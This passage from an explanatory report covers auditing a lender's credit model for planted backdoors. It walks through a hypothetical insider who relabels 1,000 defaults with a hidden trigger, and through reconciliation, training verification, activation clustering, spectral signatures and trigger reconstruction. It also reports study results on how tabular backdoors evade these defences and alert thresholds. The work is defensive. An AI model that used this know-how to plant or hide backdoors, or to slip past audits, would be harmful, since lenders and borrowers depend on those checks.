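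FICO, the credit-scoring company, keeps a stronger record by documenting model development in a blockchain, according to its *More Than an Audit Trail*. Each entry in this log contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. FICO has a US patent on this use. The blockchain also holds limits for monitoring the model's internal features after release, and FICO says it doesn't release a model without them. In its example, two features should be active together 1% of the time, and an alert goes out if the rate falls below 0.5% or rises above 1.2%.

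These limits would be a weak defence against a rare trigger. Suppose the lender's trigger made both features active in 20 applications out of 10,000 that would not otherwise have activated them together. The rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, but there would be no alert because the rate must exceed 1.2% to cause one. FICO is also describing its own product, and its account includes no independent test. A blockchain protects entries only after someone has made them, so it would also preserve a false entry.

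### Reconciling the records with the ledger

Hashes can't reveal a change that someone made before the first hash, but a comparison with the original records can, as with the lender's 1,000 relabelled defaults. The auditors could pick training records at random and check each one against its source. If a share $f$ of the records is false and the auditors check $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

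$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1,000 of 200,000 records were altered, $f$ is 0.5%, and the auditors need 598 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

| Altered records | Share of the table | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 5,990 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 59,900 |

The formula assumes that auditors may draw the same record twice. If they avoid repeats, the last figure drops to about 51,800, still more than a quarter of the table. At ten minutes a check, 598 checks take about 100 hours and 5,990 take about 1,000. The smaller attacks are realistic, since Kühlem and colleagues needed at most 30 crafted records in their insurance experiments.

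A clean sample doesn't rule out tampering. If the attacker had altered 500 records, a sample of 598 would miss all of them 22% of the time. If checkers also overlook one false record in five, they need to check 748 records instead of 598 for the same chance of detecting tampering.

Even if the sample contains altered records, the auditors may not recognise them as an attack. A sample of 598 would contain about three altered records on average. If another 2% of the table differs from the ledger for innocent reasons, such as typing errors and late payments, the sample would also contain about 12 of those. The auditors could easily dismiss all 15 as ordinary mistakes.

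Starting from the ledger can take far fewer checks. Suppose 20,000 of the 200,000 loans defaulted, including all 1,000 of the attacker's records. Then 5% of the ledger's defaults appear as repaid in the training table, and auditors who sample only from those defaults need 59 checks instead of 598. Comparing totals is even quicker, because the ledger has 20,000 defaults and the table has 19,000. But an attacker could hide that gap by relabelling 1,000 repaid loans as defaults, and both shortcuts work only if the auditors have guessed which way the attacker changed the labels.

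Using a program to compare every record therefore makes more sense. The program matches the two sources by loan number and compares every field they share. An ordinary computer can easily do this for 200,000 loans, and it will find ten altered records as surely as 1,000.

The auditors then have to explain the mismatches. With the same 2% rate of innocent differences, the program would report about 5,000 mismatches, including 1,000 from the attacker. The auditors can remove groups with a known cause, such as incomes that one system rounds to the nearest hundred or loans that borrowers repaid after the lender built the table. They should check each cause against the records, because "late repayment" could seem to explain all 1,000 poisoned labels. Any unexplained records can then go into the statistical search for planted patterns, which can also find poisoned records that match their source.

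Comparing the training table with the ledger is useful only if the attacker couldn't change both, and an engineer who can edit the table may also be able to edit the ledger. Money received in the lender's bank account is better evidence of repayment than a field in the lender's database, and a signed contract is better evidence of the loan's term. The attacker gave each poisoned record a term of 42 months, so a contract for 36 months would expose the change even if the label were correct.

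### Who could change the records

The auditors next narrow down when the change happened. If the records were correct in Monday's output and wrong in Wednesday's table, the auditors need a list of everyone who could write to the table between those times. The list should reflect the permissions in force then and include automated accounts and shared passwords. A single command that changed 1,000 rows would stand out in the database log, but the same number of changes made at 20 a day over 50 days might look like routine corrections.

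If the engineers can edit the log, the auditors should look for a copy in a system that the engineers can't reach. The lender also needs to keep the log long enough, because a 12-month log won't help with a model that is 18 months old. The same review covers the training code and the live model file, and it is worth doing even if every record matches the ledger, because it may reveal code changes that no second person approved.

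### Retraining the model

A table that matches the ledger may still not be the one that produced the live model. To test this, the auditors rerun the recorded code on the recorded data and compare the resulting model with the live one. A close match suggests that nobody swapped the model file, edited its parameters or used different training code. It doesn't suggest that the data is clean, because if the recorded table contains the 1,000 poisoned records, the new model will learn the same backdoor and still match the live one.

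When reconciliation has found altered records, the auditors can retrain the model twice. Retraining on the table as recorded tests whether that table produced the deployed model, and retraining on the corrected table shows how the alterations changed the model's decisions.

How closely the results should match depends on the type of model. Many traditional credit scorecards use logistic regression, which has a single best set of parameters for a given dataset, except in special cases such as duplicated inputs. Fang, Jia and colleagues note in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that anyone who trains such a model to completion reaches the same parameters. If a scorecard's weights differ from the retrained ones by more than rounding, the difference needs an explanation. Auditors can often reproduce tree-based models exactly too, if the manifest includes the seed,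 the library version and the number of processor threads.

Neural networks are harder to reproduce by retraining. Training starts from random parameters and uses the records in random order, and graphics processors can add up the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on image classifiers. After a whole training run was repeated with the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order, the smaller network's two final sets of parameters were still 0.955 times as far apart as those of two models trained independently. Repeating only one training step at a time reduced the figure to 0.001.

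Software settings that remove some of the randomness lowered the figure for the whole run to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. They made no real difference for the larger network. A small loan model may reproduce much better, especially on an ordinary processor. To find out, the auditors can run the recorded training several times and measure how much the results vary, then use that variation to set a tolerance for the comparison with the deployed model.

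*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes a method to remove the variation that hardware differences cause in training. The trainer computes at higher precision and stores its rounding decisions, so that an auditor with different hardware can round the same way. The method slows training, takes extra storage, and requires everyone involved to trust the auditor. The paper suggests that a client could have two competing training services audit each other.

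If the parameters vary too much to compare, the auditors can compare decisions instead, but just counting disagreements could miss a backdoor. Suppose the auditors retrain the lender's model five times with different seeds, and any two of the new models disagree on about 150 of 10,000 applications. A backdoor in the deployed model that changes 13 refusals to approvals wouldn't stand out from that variation. A better method is to look at the applications that the deployed model approves and all five retrained models refuse. Differences between seeds mostly affect borderline applications, on which the five models will often disagree, so the 13 should make up a larger share of this smaller group. This method works for a backdoor that came from altered code or an edited file, but if the backdoor came from the recorded data, all five retrained models may have it too.

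### Checking the training in pieces

Auditors can check a training run in pieces, because a few steps can be reproduced far more closely than the whole run. Jia and colleagues used this idea in proof-of-learning, a method for showing that someone did the work of training a model. The trainer saves checkpoints of the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts that stretch if the result is within a set tolerance of the saved parameters. To save time, the original method repeats only the stretches in which the parameters changed most.

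The method has serious weaknesses. Fang and colleagues, a team that included most of the people who proposed the method, showed that logs forged with little computation could pass the check. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, moved closer to what a lineage audit needs. Their "proof-of-training-data" should convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The trainer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, and must compute the random seed from the data itself:

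$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_n)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training records, $\circ$ joins strings, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number that the trainer chooses. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the trainer later falsifies one record, the seed changes, and the whole data order changes too and no longer matches the saved checkpoints. Deriving the seed this way also limits the trainer's ability to tamper with the randomness of training.

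The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly led to it. Models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen, so their error on those records should drop. For a record $d$ and a checkpoint with parameters $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen records}-\text{loss on } d,$$

where loss is the model's error. The value should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on $d$. In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, checking 1% of the data was enough to spot false checkpoints, and the authors put the cost of their new tests at 1.3% of the original training.

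But the overfitting test can only examine data that the trainer declares, so the verifier can't use it to check for records added secretly. Repeating the affected part of the training revealed even small additions, but the verifier has to choose the right part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through a few extra records or small edits to the parameters. They also expect that the test may need adjusting for models trained with many passes over a small dataset, as a neural loan model probably would be.

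Two papers from 2026 improve on this. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer builds a signed, append-only record during training. At every step, the software stores a compact fingerprint of the parameters and a hash of the data, and it repeats a random 1% of the steps to check them. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system almost always detected hidden additions, removals and substitutions that were large enough for effective poisoning. Training took up to 19% longer in the main tests. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify the signing software, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is an insider who controls the machine.

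Spot checks of this kind work well against the attack in which altered code stamps the trigger onto one record in 200 as it loads. Suppose the lender's model is a neural network that trains on 128 records at a time. A pass through the table takes about 1,563 steps, and about 740 of them (47%) would include at least one stamped record. If each of these altered steps has an independent 1% chance of being repeated, and the comparison detects every altered step that is repeated, the chance of missing them all in one pass is below 0.1%. An attack that changed only one step would go undetected 99% of the time.

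*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested models closer in size to a lender's. One was a small neural network trained on 170,000 rows of physics data with 28 columns. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps and commits to the checkpoints with a Merkle root after each pass through the data. The verifier picks 10 segments at random and repeats them. If the trainer faked a share $s$ of the segments, the chance that $k$ checks miss every fake one is at most $(1-s)^k$, so the verifier needs to check 29 segments to have a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fake. With 10 segments, 31% to 47% of such runs passed, depending on the type of model.

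All the runs with poisoned labels failed the check, but this result doesn't carry over directly to the lender. The smallest attack poisoned 10% of the rows, 20 times the lender's 0.5%, and at the lender's rate the difference might fall within the tolerance. The verifier also had the correct data to compare with. If the poisoned table had been declared instead, retraining on it would have reproduced the result and the run would have passed.

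Nguyen and colleagues warn that someone who plants a backdoor by tampering with a single segment would be caught only 1.5% to 12% of the time. For a small model, auditors can easily fix this by checking every segment. The network for the physics data had about 300,000 parameters, and its training was divided into about 664 segments. Repeating 10 segments took 0.38 seconds, so repeating all of them would take about 25 seconds, roughly as long as training the model once. The checkpoints took up about 2.3 gigabytes in total. Auditors should also confirm that each segment starts with the parameters at which the last one ended, and that the final segment ends at the deployed model. Nguyen and colleagues left this step to a full implementation, but without it a trainer could submit the log of one run and the model from another.

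A bank that buys a model can't do any of this if the vendor refuses to share its data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the underlying data, may eventually help. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that training on that dataset produced that model. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, such as the number of records with a 42-month term and a repaid label, but they would have to know what to ask for. Another system in the survey proves that a decision tree's training respected fairness constraints. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a model learned from an authorised dataset, but by design it doesn't cover how the training was done, so it can't be used to check the training code.

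Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical, and cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. Speed is less of a problem for a loan model with a few hundred thousand parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* points out a more basic limit, which is that verifying the training means little without credible claims about the data.

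### What lineage can't show

A record can be false before it reaches the lender. If a dishonest broker submits applications with invented incomes, the ledger and the training table will contain the same false values, so reconciling them will not reveal the fraud. Auditors can check payslips or the borrower's bank statements, but only for a sample, and the broker may have forged those too.

Lineage also can't establish whether an authorised change was honest. Suppose an engineer writes a job to "correct mislabelled loans", a colleague approves it after a quick look, and the job relabels the 1,000 defaults. Every hash will match, every signature will be valid, and the manifest will record who wrote the job and when it ran. The auditors will still need to check the ledger to discover that the corrections were false, and they can't determine from the lineage whether the engineer made a mistake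 or planted a backdoor.

When a lender buys training data, its own lineage records begin on the day the file arrives. The file's hash can show that nobody has changed it since then, but not how the seller collected or labelled the records. The lender can ask for the seller's lineage records, and Debevoise reports that the Treasury suggests asking vendors how much they rely on other suppliers for data or models. The lender can also check any records that overlap with its own. If 3% of a purchased set of fraud cases involve its customers, it can compare those labels with its own investigations, though a seller who expects this could label those cases correctly and tamper with others.

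If a vendor delivers a model without training records, auditors can confirm only that the vendor signed the model file and that the bank is running that same file.

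## Searching the training data for planted records

Reconciling the training table with the ledger can leave thousands of unexplained mismatches, and it can't expose a record that was already false when it reached the ledger. A statistical search can help with both problems, because poisoned records all carry the trigger, and in most attacks they also share a label that doesn't fit the rest of the record.

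### Simple checks

Auditors can first search for values that no genuine record should contain, such as a negative income or a loan term the lender has never offered. They can then look for near-duplicates, or records that match in all but a few fields, because an attacker who fabricates records may build them from one template. Neither check would find the planted records at the invented lender, where the attacker altered 1,000 different real loans and used only plausible values.

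Counting combinations of values works better there. Suppose that among honest loans, 1% have a stated income ending in 37, 8% are for home repairs and 1% run for 42 months. If these are independent, only one or two of the 200,000 loans should have all three, yet about 1,000 do. The auditors don't know which fields to combine, but a computer can count every combination of values in every group of three fields within hours. The search should treat the last two digits of income as a separate field. Without that field, 42-month loans for home repairs would still appear about 1,160 times instead of the expected 160. If the attacker had planted only 37 records, that count would be 197, which would be easy to overlook among thousands of other combinations.

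Auditors can also look for combinations whose records all have the same label. Borrowers repaid about 90% of the lender's loans, so 30 genuine loans have a 4% chance of all being repaid, and a search over millions of combinations will find many such groups. In a search of 82 million combinations (72,000 for each of the 1,140 possible groups of three fields), a combination needs about 200 loans, all repaid, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 1,000 poisoned records exceed that number, but 37 wouldn't. If the attacker had wanted the model to refuse people, ten loans that all defaulted would be enough, because defaults are rare, but someone who attacks a loan or fraud model usually wants the common answer.

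When a lender buys data and has no ledger to check it against, auditors can compare each label with the labels of the most similar records. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a version of this check found over 99% of the planted images in two poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Repayment is much harder to predict than the subject of a photograph. On the loan data in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, even clean models were right only 66% or 67% of the time. In a table of 200,000 such loans, about 67,000 labels would contradict the model's prediction even without an attack.

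General-purpose outlier detectors are a poor substitute for these checks. *CatBack* tested two of them on poisoned tables. In a table of census incomes with 520 poisoned records, Isolation Forest, which looks for records that a few random splits separate from the rest, flagged 520 records, all of them clean. DBSCAN, which looks for records in regions with few others, found 94 of the poisoned records but also flagged 56% of the clean ones, which is worse than picking records at random. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that inputs with a trigger may overlap substantially with clean ones, so auditors can't find them just by looking for unusual records.

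### Activation clustering

A poisoned record that looks ordinary in the table may stand out inside the model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) builds on the fact that a backdoored network gives honest and poisoned records the same answer for different reasons. The lender's model predicts repayment for an honest loan because of the borrower's income and debts, and for a poisoned one because of the trigger. This difference should show up in the internal representation, the numbers the network computes before its final output.

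The auditors first train a network on the suspect table, run every training record through it and save the values in its last hidden layer. They separate the records by label and compress each record's values to a few numbers, because distances between records become less informative when each record has hundreds of values. Then they use k-means to split each label's records into two clusters. K-means chooses two centres, assigns each record to the nearer one, and adjusts the centres until it can't reduce the squared distances between records and their centres any further.

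K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the auditors still have to judge them. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- **Size.** In their experiments, clean data split into clusters of roughly equal size, while over 99% of poisoned records ended up in a cluster apart from the honest ones. A very small cluster is therefore suspicious.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how clearly two clusters are separated. Chen and colleagues found that a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 was reasonable on their data.
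- **Retraining.** The auditors retrain the network without one cluster and ask the new network to classify the records they removed. If it gives more of them another label than their own, the cluster is probably poisoned. For example, if the new network predicted default for 650 of the lender's 1,000 poisoned loans and repayment for 350, the cluster would fail this test.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. A loan table with few poisoned records would be harder. Of the 181,000 loans labeled as repaid in the lender's table, 1,000 (0.55%) are poisoned. K-means can reduce the squared distances a lot by splitting a large group in half, but only a little by separating a tiny one. If honest loans follow a normal distribution, a rough calculation suggests that k-means would split them in half unless the poisoned loans were about 11 standard deviations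 away.

The separation test can also give false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) computed silhouette scores for sets of images with and without backdoor samples. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored high enough to look poisoned.

### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures give each record a score instead of forcing the records into two clusters. The method, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, has five steps:

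1. Train a neural network on the suspect table and save the internal representation $R(x_i)$ of each training record $x_i$.
2. Take all $n$ records with one label, compute their average representation $\bar R$, and subtract it from each record's representation.
3. Find the direction $v$, a vector of length one, in which these centred representations vary most.
4. Give each record the score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i).$$

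5. Inspect the records with the highest scores, then repeat for the other labels.

The dot product measures how far a record lies from the average along $v$. The formula squares it to remove the sign, because the auditors don't know which side of the average the poisoned records will be on.

Here is an example with six loans labelled as repaid and a network whose internal representation has only two numbers. Loan F is the poisoned one.

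| Loan | Representation | After subtracting the average (3, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| C | (4, 1) | (1, −2) | 0.5 |
| D | (1, 4) | (−2, 1) | 0.5 |
| E | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| F | (8, 8) | (5, 5) | 50 |

The centred points vary most along the diagonal, so $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Loan F's projection onto $v$ is $(5+5)/\sqrt{2}$, about 7.07, and its square is 50. Most of the variance along the diagonal comes from loan F, so the method finds the right direction without a label marking the poisoned loan.

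On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 and removed the 375 images with the highest scores. Across the eight attacks of this size in their main results, 0 to 57 poisoned images remained. After they retrained the network on the remaining data, the attack success rate fell to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. When they applied the method directly to the images instead of the network's internal representations, the signal was too weak to detect. Auditors of a loan model would therefore probably have to score the network's internal representations of the records rather than the raw table.

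The method can fail when poisoned records are rare or honest ones vary a lot. If poisoned records make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the records with a given label, and their average representation lies a distance $\Delta$ from the honest average, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance in the direction between the two averages. Suppose honest loans have a standard deviation of 1 in their most variable direction, perhaps because small personal loans differ so much from large business ones. The poisoned loans differ from them in another direction, in which honest loans have a standard deviation of 0.5. If $\Delta$ is 4, the averages are eight of these standard deviations apart, so anyone who knew the direction could easily separate the groups. But at the lender's share of 0.55%, the poisoned loans raise the variance in that direction only from 0.25 to 0.34. The method therefore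 picks the direction with variance 1 and gives its highest scores to unusual honest loans.

Tran and colleagues proved that their scores will separate the groups, with an error rate below $\varepsilon$ in each, if

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. If 5% of the records are poisoned, a gap of 11 standard deviations is enough for this guarantee. At 0.55% it takes 33. The method may still work with a smaller gap, as the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

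They also tested it on a more varied class, "pets", made by merging cats and dogs. It still worked well, leaving at most six poisoned images, but a bank's clean loan records may differ from each other more than cats differ from dogs.

### SPECTRE and other robust methods

SPECTRE, a later method, tries to remove the variation among clean records before looking for poisoned ones. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes its two main steps. The first estimates the average and covariance of the clean records' representations in a way that a few poisoned records can't distort much. The second, called whitening, rescales the representations so that clean records vary equally in every direction.

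In the example above, whitening would stretch the direction with standard deviation 0.5 to match the others, and the gap would grow from 4 to 8. The poisoned loans would then raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1.35, making it the most variable direction. The covariance estimate used for whitening has to be robust. An ordinary estimate would include the poisoned loans, so whitening would scale the variance in that direction back to 1, and the direction would no longer stand out.

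Wang, Hayase and colleagues (*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, 2022) use SPECTRE to filter the contributions of participants who train a model jointly. SPECTRE scores each contribution for abnormality, and they set the cut-off to remove 1.5 times as many contributions as they think could be malicious. They found that SPECTRE worked best of the filters they compared, but no filter removed every malicious contribution. When they trained a model on handwritten characters for 12,000 rounds with 3% of participants malicious, the attack's success rate eventually approached 100% against every existing defence they tested.

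This matters to a lender that updates its model each quarter by continuing to train the previous version. Even if a filter catches 95% of the poisoned records each time, the model keeps learning from the remaining 5%, and the effect can build up across versions. Training each version from scratch on filtered data prevents this buildup, but the records the filter missed are still in the training data.

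### Tree models and data attribution

Many credit models are ensembles of decision trees, which don't have internal representations. Auditors have at least three possible substitutes. They can record the leaf each loan reaches in every tree and use that list as its representation, so that loans are similar if they usually reach the same leaves. They can calculate how much each field raised or lowered a loan's score, because the trigger fields should account for an unusually large share of a poisoned loan's score. Or they can train a neural network on the same table just for the search. The last option seems reasonable because, in both *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* and *CatBack*, training on poisoned data put backdoors in neural networks and in XGBoost, a widely used tree model. Both studies also ran spectral signatures on neural networks trained on poisoned tables, with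 mixed results, but neither reports testing leaf lists or field contributions.

Data attribution works in the opposite direction, starting from a decision and estimating which training records contributed to it. One technique, the influence function, estimates how the model's error on a decision $z'$ would change if a training record $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z,z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

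Here $\nabla L$ is how a record's error changes with each parameter, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. If $z'$ is an approval with the trigger, the records that contributed most to it should include many of the 1,000 poisoned ones.

Finding a $z'$ is difficult. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model doesn't misclassify typical test examples. Attribution is therefore more useful after auditors have found a suspicious approval through testing or a review of the decision log. Even then, each poisoned record may have little influence, since 999 others train the model on the same pattern. Auditors get a clearer result if they remove a whole suspected group, retrain the model and see whether the approval turns into a refusal. This also works for tree models, which have no gradients.

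### Results on loans and other tables

Most of the evidence so far comes from images. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* is much closer to the lender's problem. It used four datasets: about 589,000 loans, 581,000 patches of forest, 11 million simulated particle collisions and 100,000 objects from a sky survey. The study tested attacks on TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, three transformers, which are neural networks that learn how fields relate to one another. It then repeated the attacks on XGBoost and DeepFM, another neural network.

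The attack success rate was close to 100% in most cases, at poisoning rates of about 3% or less, and clean accuracy barely changed. The most extreme result was on the forest data, where 37 poisoned records, or 0.01% of the training set, were enough to backdoor TabNet. Most of the exceptions fell only modestly short. When the trigger used only ordinary values, SAINT averaged 90% on the sky survey at a 3% poisoning rate, and five runs of DeepFM on the loan data ranged from 81% to 99%. Attacks that left every label correct, which a search for false labels would miss, also worked in most cases, though they needed about twice as many poisoned records on the loan data.

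Smaller datasets may be harder to attack this way. *CatBack*, which shares several authors with the earlier study, reran the ordinary-value attack at a 2% poisoning rate on a table of about 32,600 census records. The attack succeeded only 2% to 19% of the time, depending on the model.

The earlier study tested spectral signatures on TabNet, using the 64 numbers that enter its last layer. On most of the data, histograms of the scores showed a clear gap between poisoned and clean records. On the particle data, the two groups overlapped when the trigger used ordinary values, probably because those values already made a clean model predict the attacker's answer in most cases, so the model had little to learn from the poisoned records. When the attacker knew about the defence and adapted the attack, spectral signatures mostly failed. On the forest data, the poisoned records still formed a visible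 group, but so did some records in a class that nobody had attacked. The researchers could also colour the poisoned records in their histograms, whereas auditors would see only one set of scores and have to decide whether a small bump at one end was a sign of poisoning.

The study also tested fine-pruning, which is meant to remove a backdoor without finding the records that caused it. The method deletes the neurons least active on clean data, then trains the remaining network on clean records to restore its accuracy. The test used FT-Transformer on the forest data.

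| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After further training | 92.1% | 4.2% |

To remove the backdoor, the researchers had to delete half of the output neurons in the pruned layers, and the attack success rate didn't start to fall until about 20% were gone. They could measure that rate because they knew the trigger. Auditors don't know the trigger, so they can't tell when to stop pruning. Accuracy also remained 3.3 percentage points lower. On the lender's 10,000 applications a month, that would mean about 330 more mistakes to prevent 13 wrongly approved loans. Retraining on corrected data would be better for the lender.

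### CatBack and later defences

*CatBack* (2025) reports a stronger attack, tested on five datasets (census incomes, bank marketing, forest cover, card fraud and particle collisions) and four models (XGBoost, TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer). At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases. *CatBack* also tests four defences, with results reported at a 2% poisoning rate.

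| Defence | Sign of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Finds or removes the poisoned records | Failed in more than 75% of cases |
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly score above 2 | Highest score for a backdoored model was 1.52 |
| Beatrix | Log anomaly score above 2 | Highest score was 0.11 |
| Fine-pruning | Low attack success rate afterwards | Still above 60% in 9 of 12 tests |

The test of spectral signatures favoured the defence. The detector was given the exact poisoning rate, which an auditor wouldn't have, and the study describes the settings as the least favourable it found for the attacker. The study's introduction reports a failure rate of over 78%.

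Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for small input changes that push many inputs to the same output, gave its highest score, 1.91, to a clean model. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations within a model's internal representations, and most of its scores were close to −0.39, well below the detection threshold. Fine-pruning worked in some cases. On the card-fraud data, it cut attack success to 0.15% for FT-Transformer, but attacks on SAINT still succeeded 91% of the time. These three tests covered only neural networks, so they don't show how the defences would perform on tree models.

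A commercial platform didn't help either. The researchers trained models on poisoned tables with Google's Vertex AI, which prepares data and builds models automatically. The platform gave no warning, and the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on all five datasets.

A brief search found no defences from 2025 or 2026 that answer these results on tabular data. The closest is *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests only images but addresses class imbalance, a common problem in credit data. Most detection methods assume that each label has a similar number of records, but the lender's table has almost ten repaid loans for every default, and the card-fraud data in *CatBack* has about 500 honest payments for every fraud. Lin and colleagues found that imbalance makes attacks easier when the attacker relabels records from a rare class as a common one, as the lender's attacker did.

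Class imbalance also makes poisoned records harder to find. In one attack on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures caught 55.6% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 29.7% when it was 100 times the size. The share caught by activation clustering fell from 56.1% to 39.2%.

Their own method tests each record separately by adding random noise to it several times and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities change. Predictions for poisoned images tend to be unusually stable, because a trigger is a signal strong enough to work through some noise. The threshold for flagging a record comes from a small set of clean records, for example a value that only 5% of them fall below. In the same attack, the method caught 96.7% of the poisoned images at 2:1 and all of them at 100:1. Against nine other attacks at 100:1, it caught between 52% and 80%.

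It isn't obvious how to apply this method to loans. Adding noise to an income is easy, but replacing "home repairs" with "car purchase" isn't a small change, and either edit might remove the trigger. The method also requires records that the auditors know to be clean. At the lender, these could be loans whose contracts and bank payments the auditors have already checked.

### False alarms and rare borrowers

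A method with a low false-alarm rate can still flag far more honest loans than poisoned ones. If a search wrongly flags 5% of the lender's 180,000 honest repaid loans, it produces 9,000 false alarms, while at most 1,000 records are poisoned. The actual rate may also be higher than 5%. Lin and colleagues set their threshold to keep the rate at or below about 6%, assuming that the clean records used to set it resemble those under inspection, but they measured rates between 3% and 25% in their comparison on CIFAR-10.

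Honest borrowers are most likely to set off an alarm when they share the same unusual traits. For example, 800 seasonal farm workers might earn most of their income in one quarter and choose loan terms to match the harvest. Because they share rare values and the network may have learned a separate rule for them, their loans could form a small, distinct group in both the table and the internal representations.

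Deleting these loans could make the next model overestimate the workers' risk of default. Suppose 720 of the workers repaid and 80 defaulted, a default rate of 10%. If the auditors screen the loans labelled as repaid and delete 400 that belong to the workers, the remaining data shows 80 defaults in 400 loans, or 20%. A model trained on this data would treat the workers as twice as risky as they are and refuse some who would have repaid. If the group overlaps with an ethnic minority or recent immigrants, the deletions would have made the model discriminatory. The experiments above didn't measure this effect, and it might not show up in overall accuracy because the group is only 0.4% of the table.

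Automatic deletion also removes legitimate records, even when it works. Tran and colleagues' procedure removes 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned records from every label, because the attacker's chosen label is unknown. At the lender, that would be 1,500 loans from each label. Even if the procedure caught all 1,000 poisoned loans, it would also delete 500 honest repaid loans and 1,500 genuine defaults, or 8% of the defaults in the table. *CatBack* reports that in most cases the scores for the other classes looked the same as those for the class under attack, so the procedure removed the same number of records from each, which reduced accuracy on clean data.

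Auditors should therefore use the scores to decide which records to examine. At ten minutes each, checking 1,500 loans would take 250 hours, but summarising them as a group can save much of that time. Chen and colleagues average the images in each cluster so that a person can quickly see what they have in common. For loans, auditors can list the values that are far more common among the flagged records than elsewhere. If two-thirds of the flagged loans run for 42 months, compared with 1% of other loans, the 42-month term is probably part of the trigger.

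The same list might instead point to farm workers and harvest dates. Repayment labels can help distinguish the farm workers from poisoned records, since some farm workers defaulted, while every poisoned record is labeled "repaid". Contracts and bank payments are better evidence, because honest borrowers' documents will match the table, however unusual the borrowers are.

If the documents show that records are false, the auditors can correct them instead of deleting them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes retraining a backdoored model on records that contain the trigger but have correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger. The lender could do this with its 1,000 altered loans, since the ledger still shows that they defaulted. Correcting the records would also give the model 1,000 more real defaults to learn from.

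## Testing the model for hidden triggers

A bank that buys a model usually can't search its training data, and a lender that trains its own may not trust the data it has. Auditors can still test the model itself if they have a copy of the file that runs in production and a small set of genuine applications. At the lender, only about one genuine application in 125,000 would have all three trigger values by chance, so the auditors have to search for the trigger rather than wait for it to appear.

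### Trigger reconstruction

Trigger reconstruction solves for an unknown trigger by looking for the smallest single change that gives every input the same label. Wang, Yao and colleagues popularized the method in 2019 with *Neural Cleanse*, which tested it on image classifiers. In a clean model, such a change has to be large because the inputs differ so much. In a backdoored model, the smallest change is no larger than the trigger, which already has this effect.

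The search describes a candidate trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern $\Delta$ holds the new values. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each part of the input, which sets how far the new value replaces the old one:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying part by part. On a loan application, a mask of 1 on the term and a pattern value of 42 would set the term to 42 months, while a mask of 0 on income would leave the income alone.

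The auditors choose an output $y_t$ and adjust the mask and pattern in small steps to minimise

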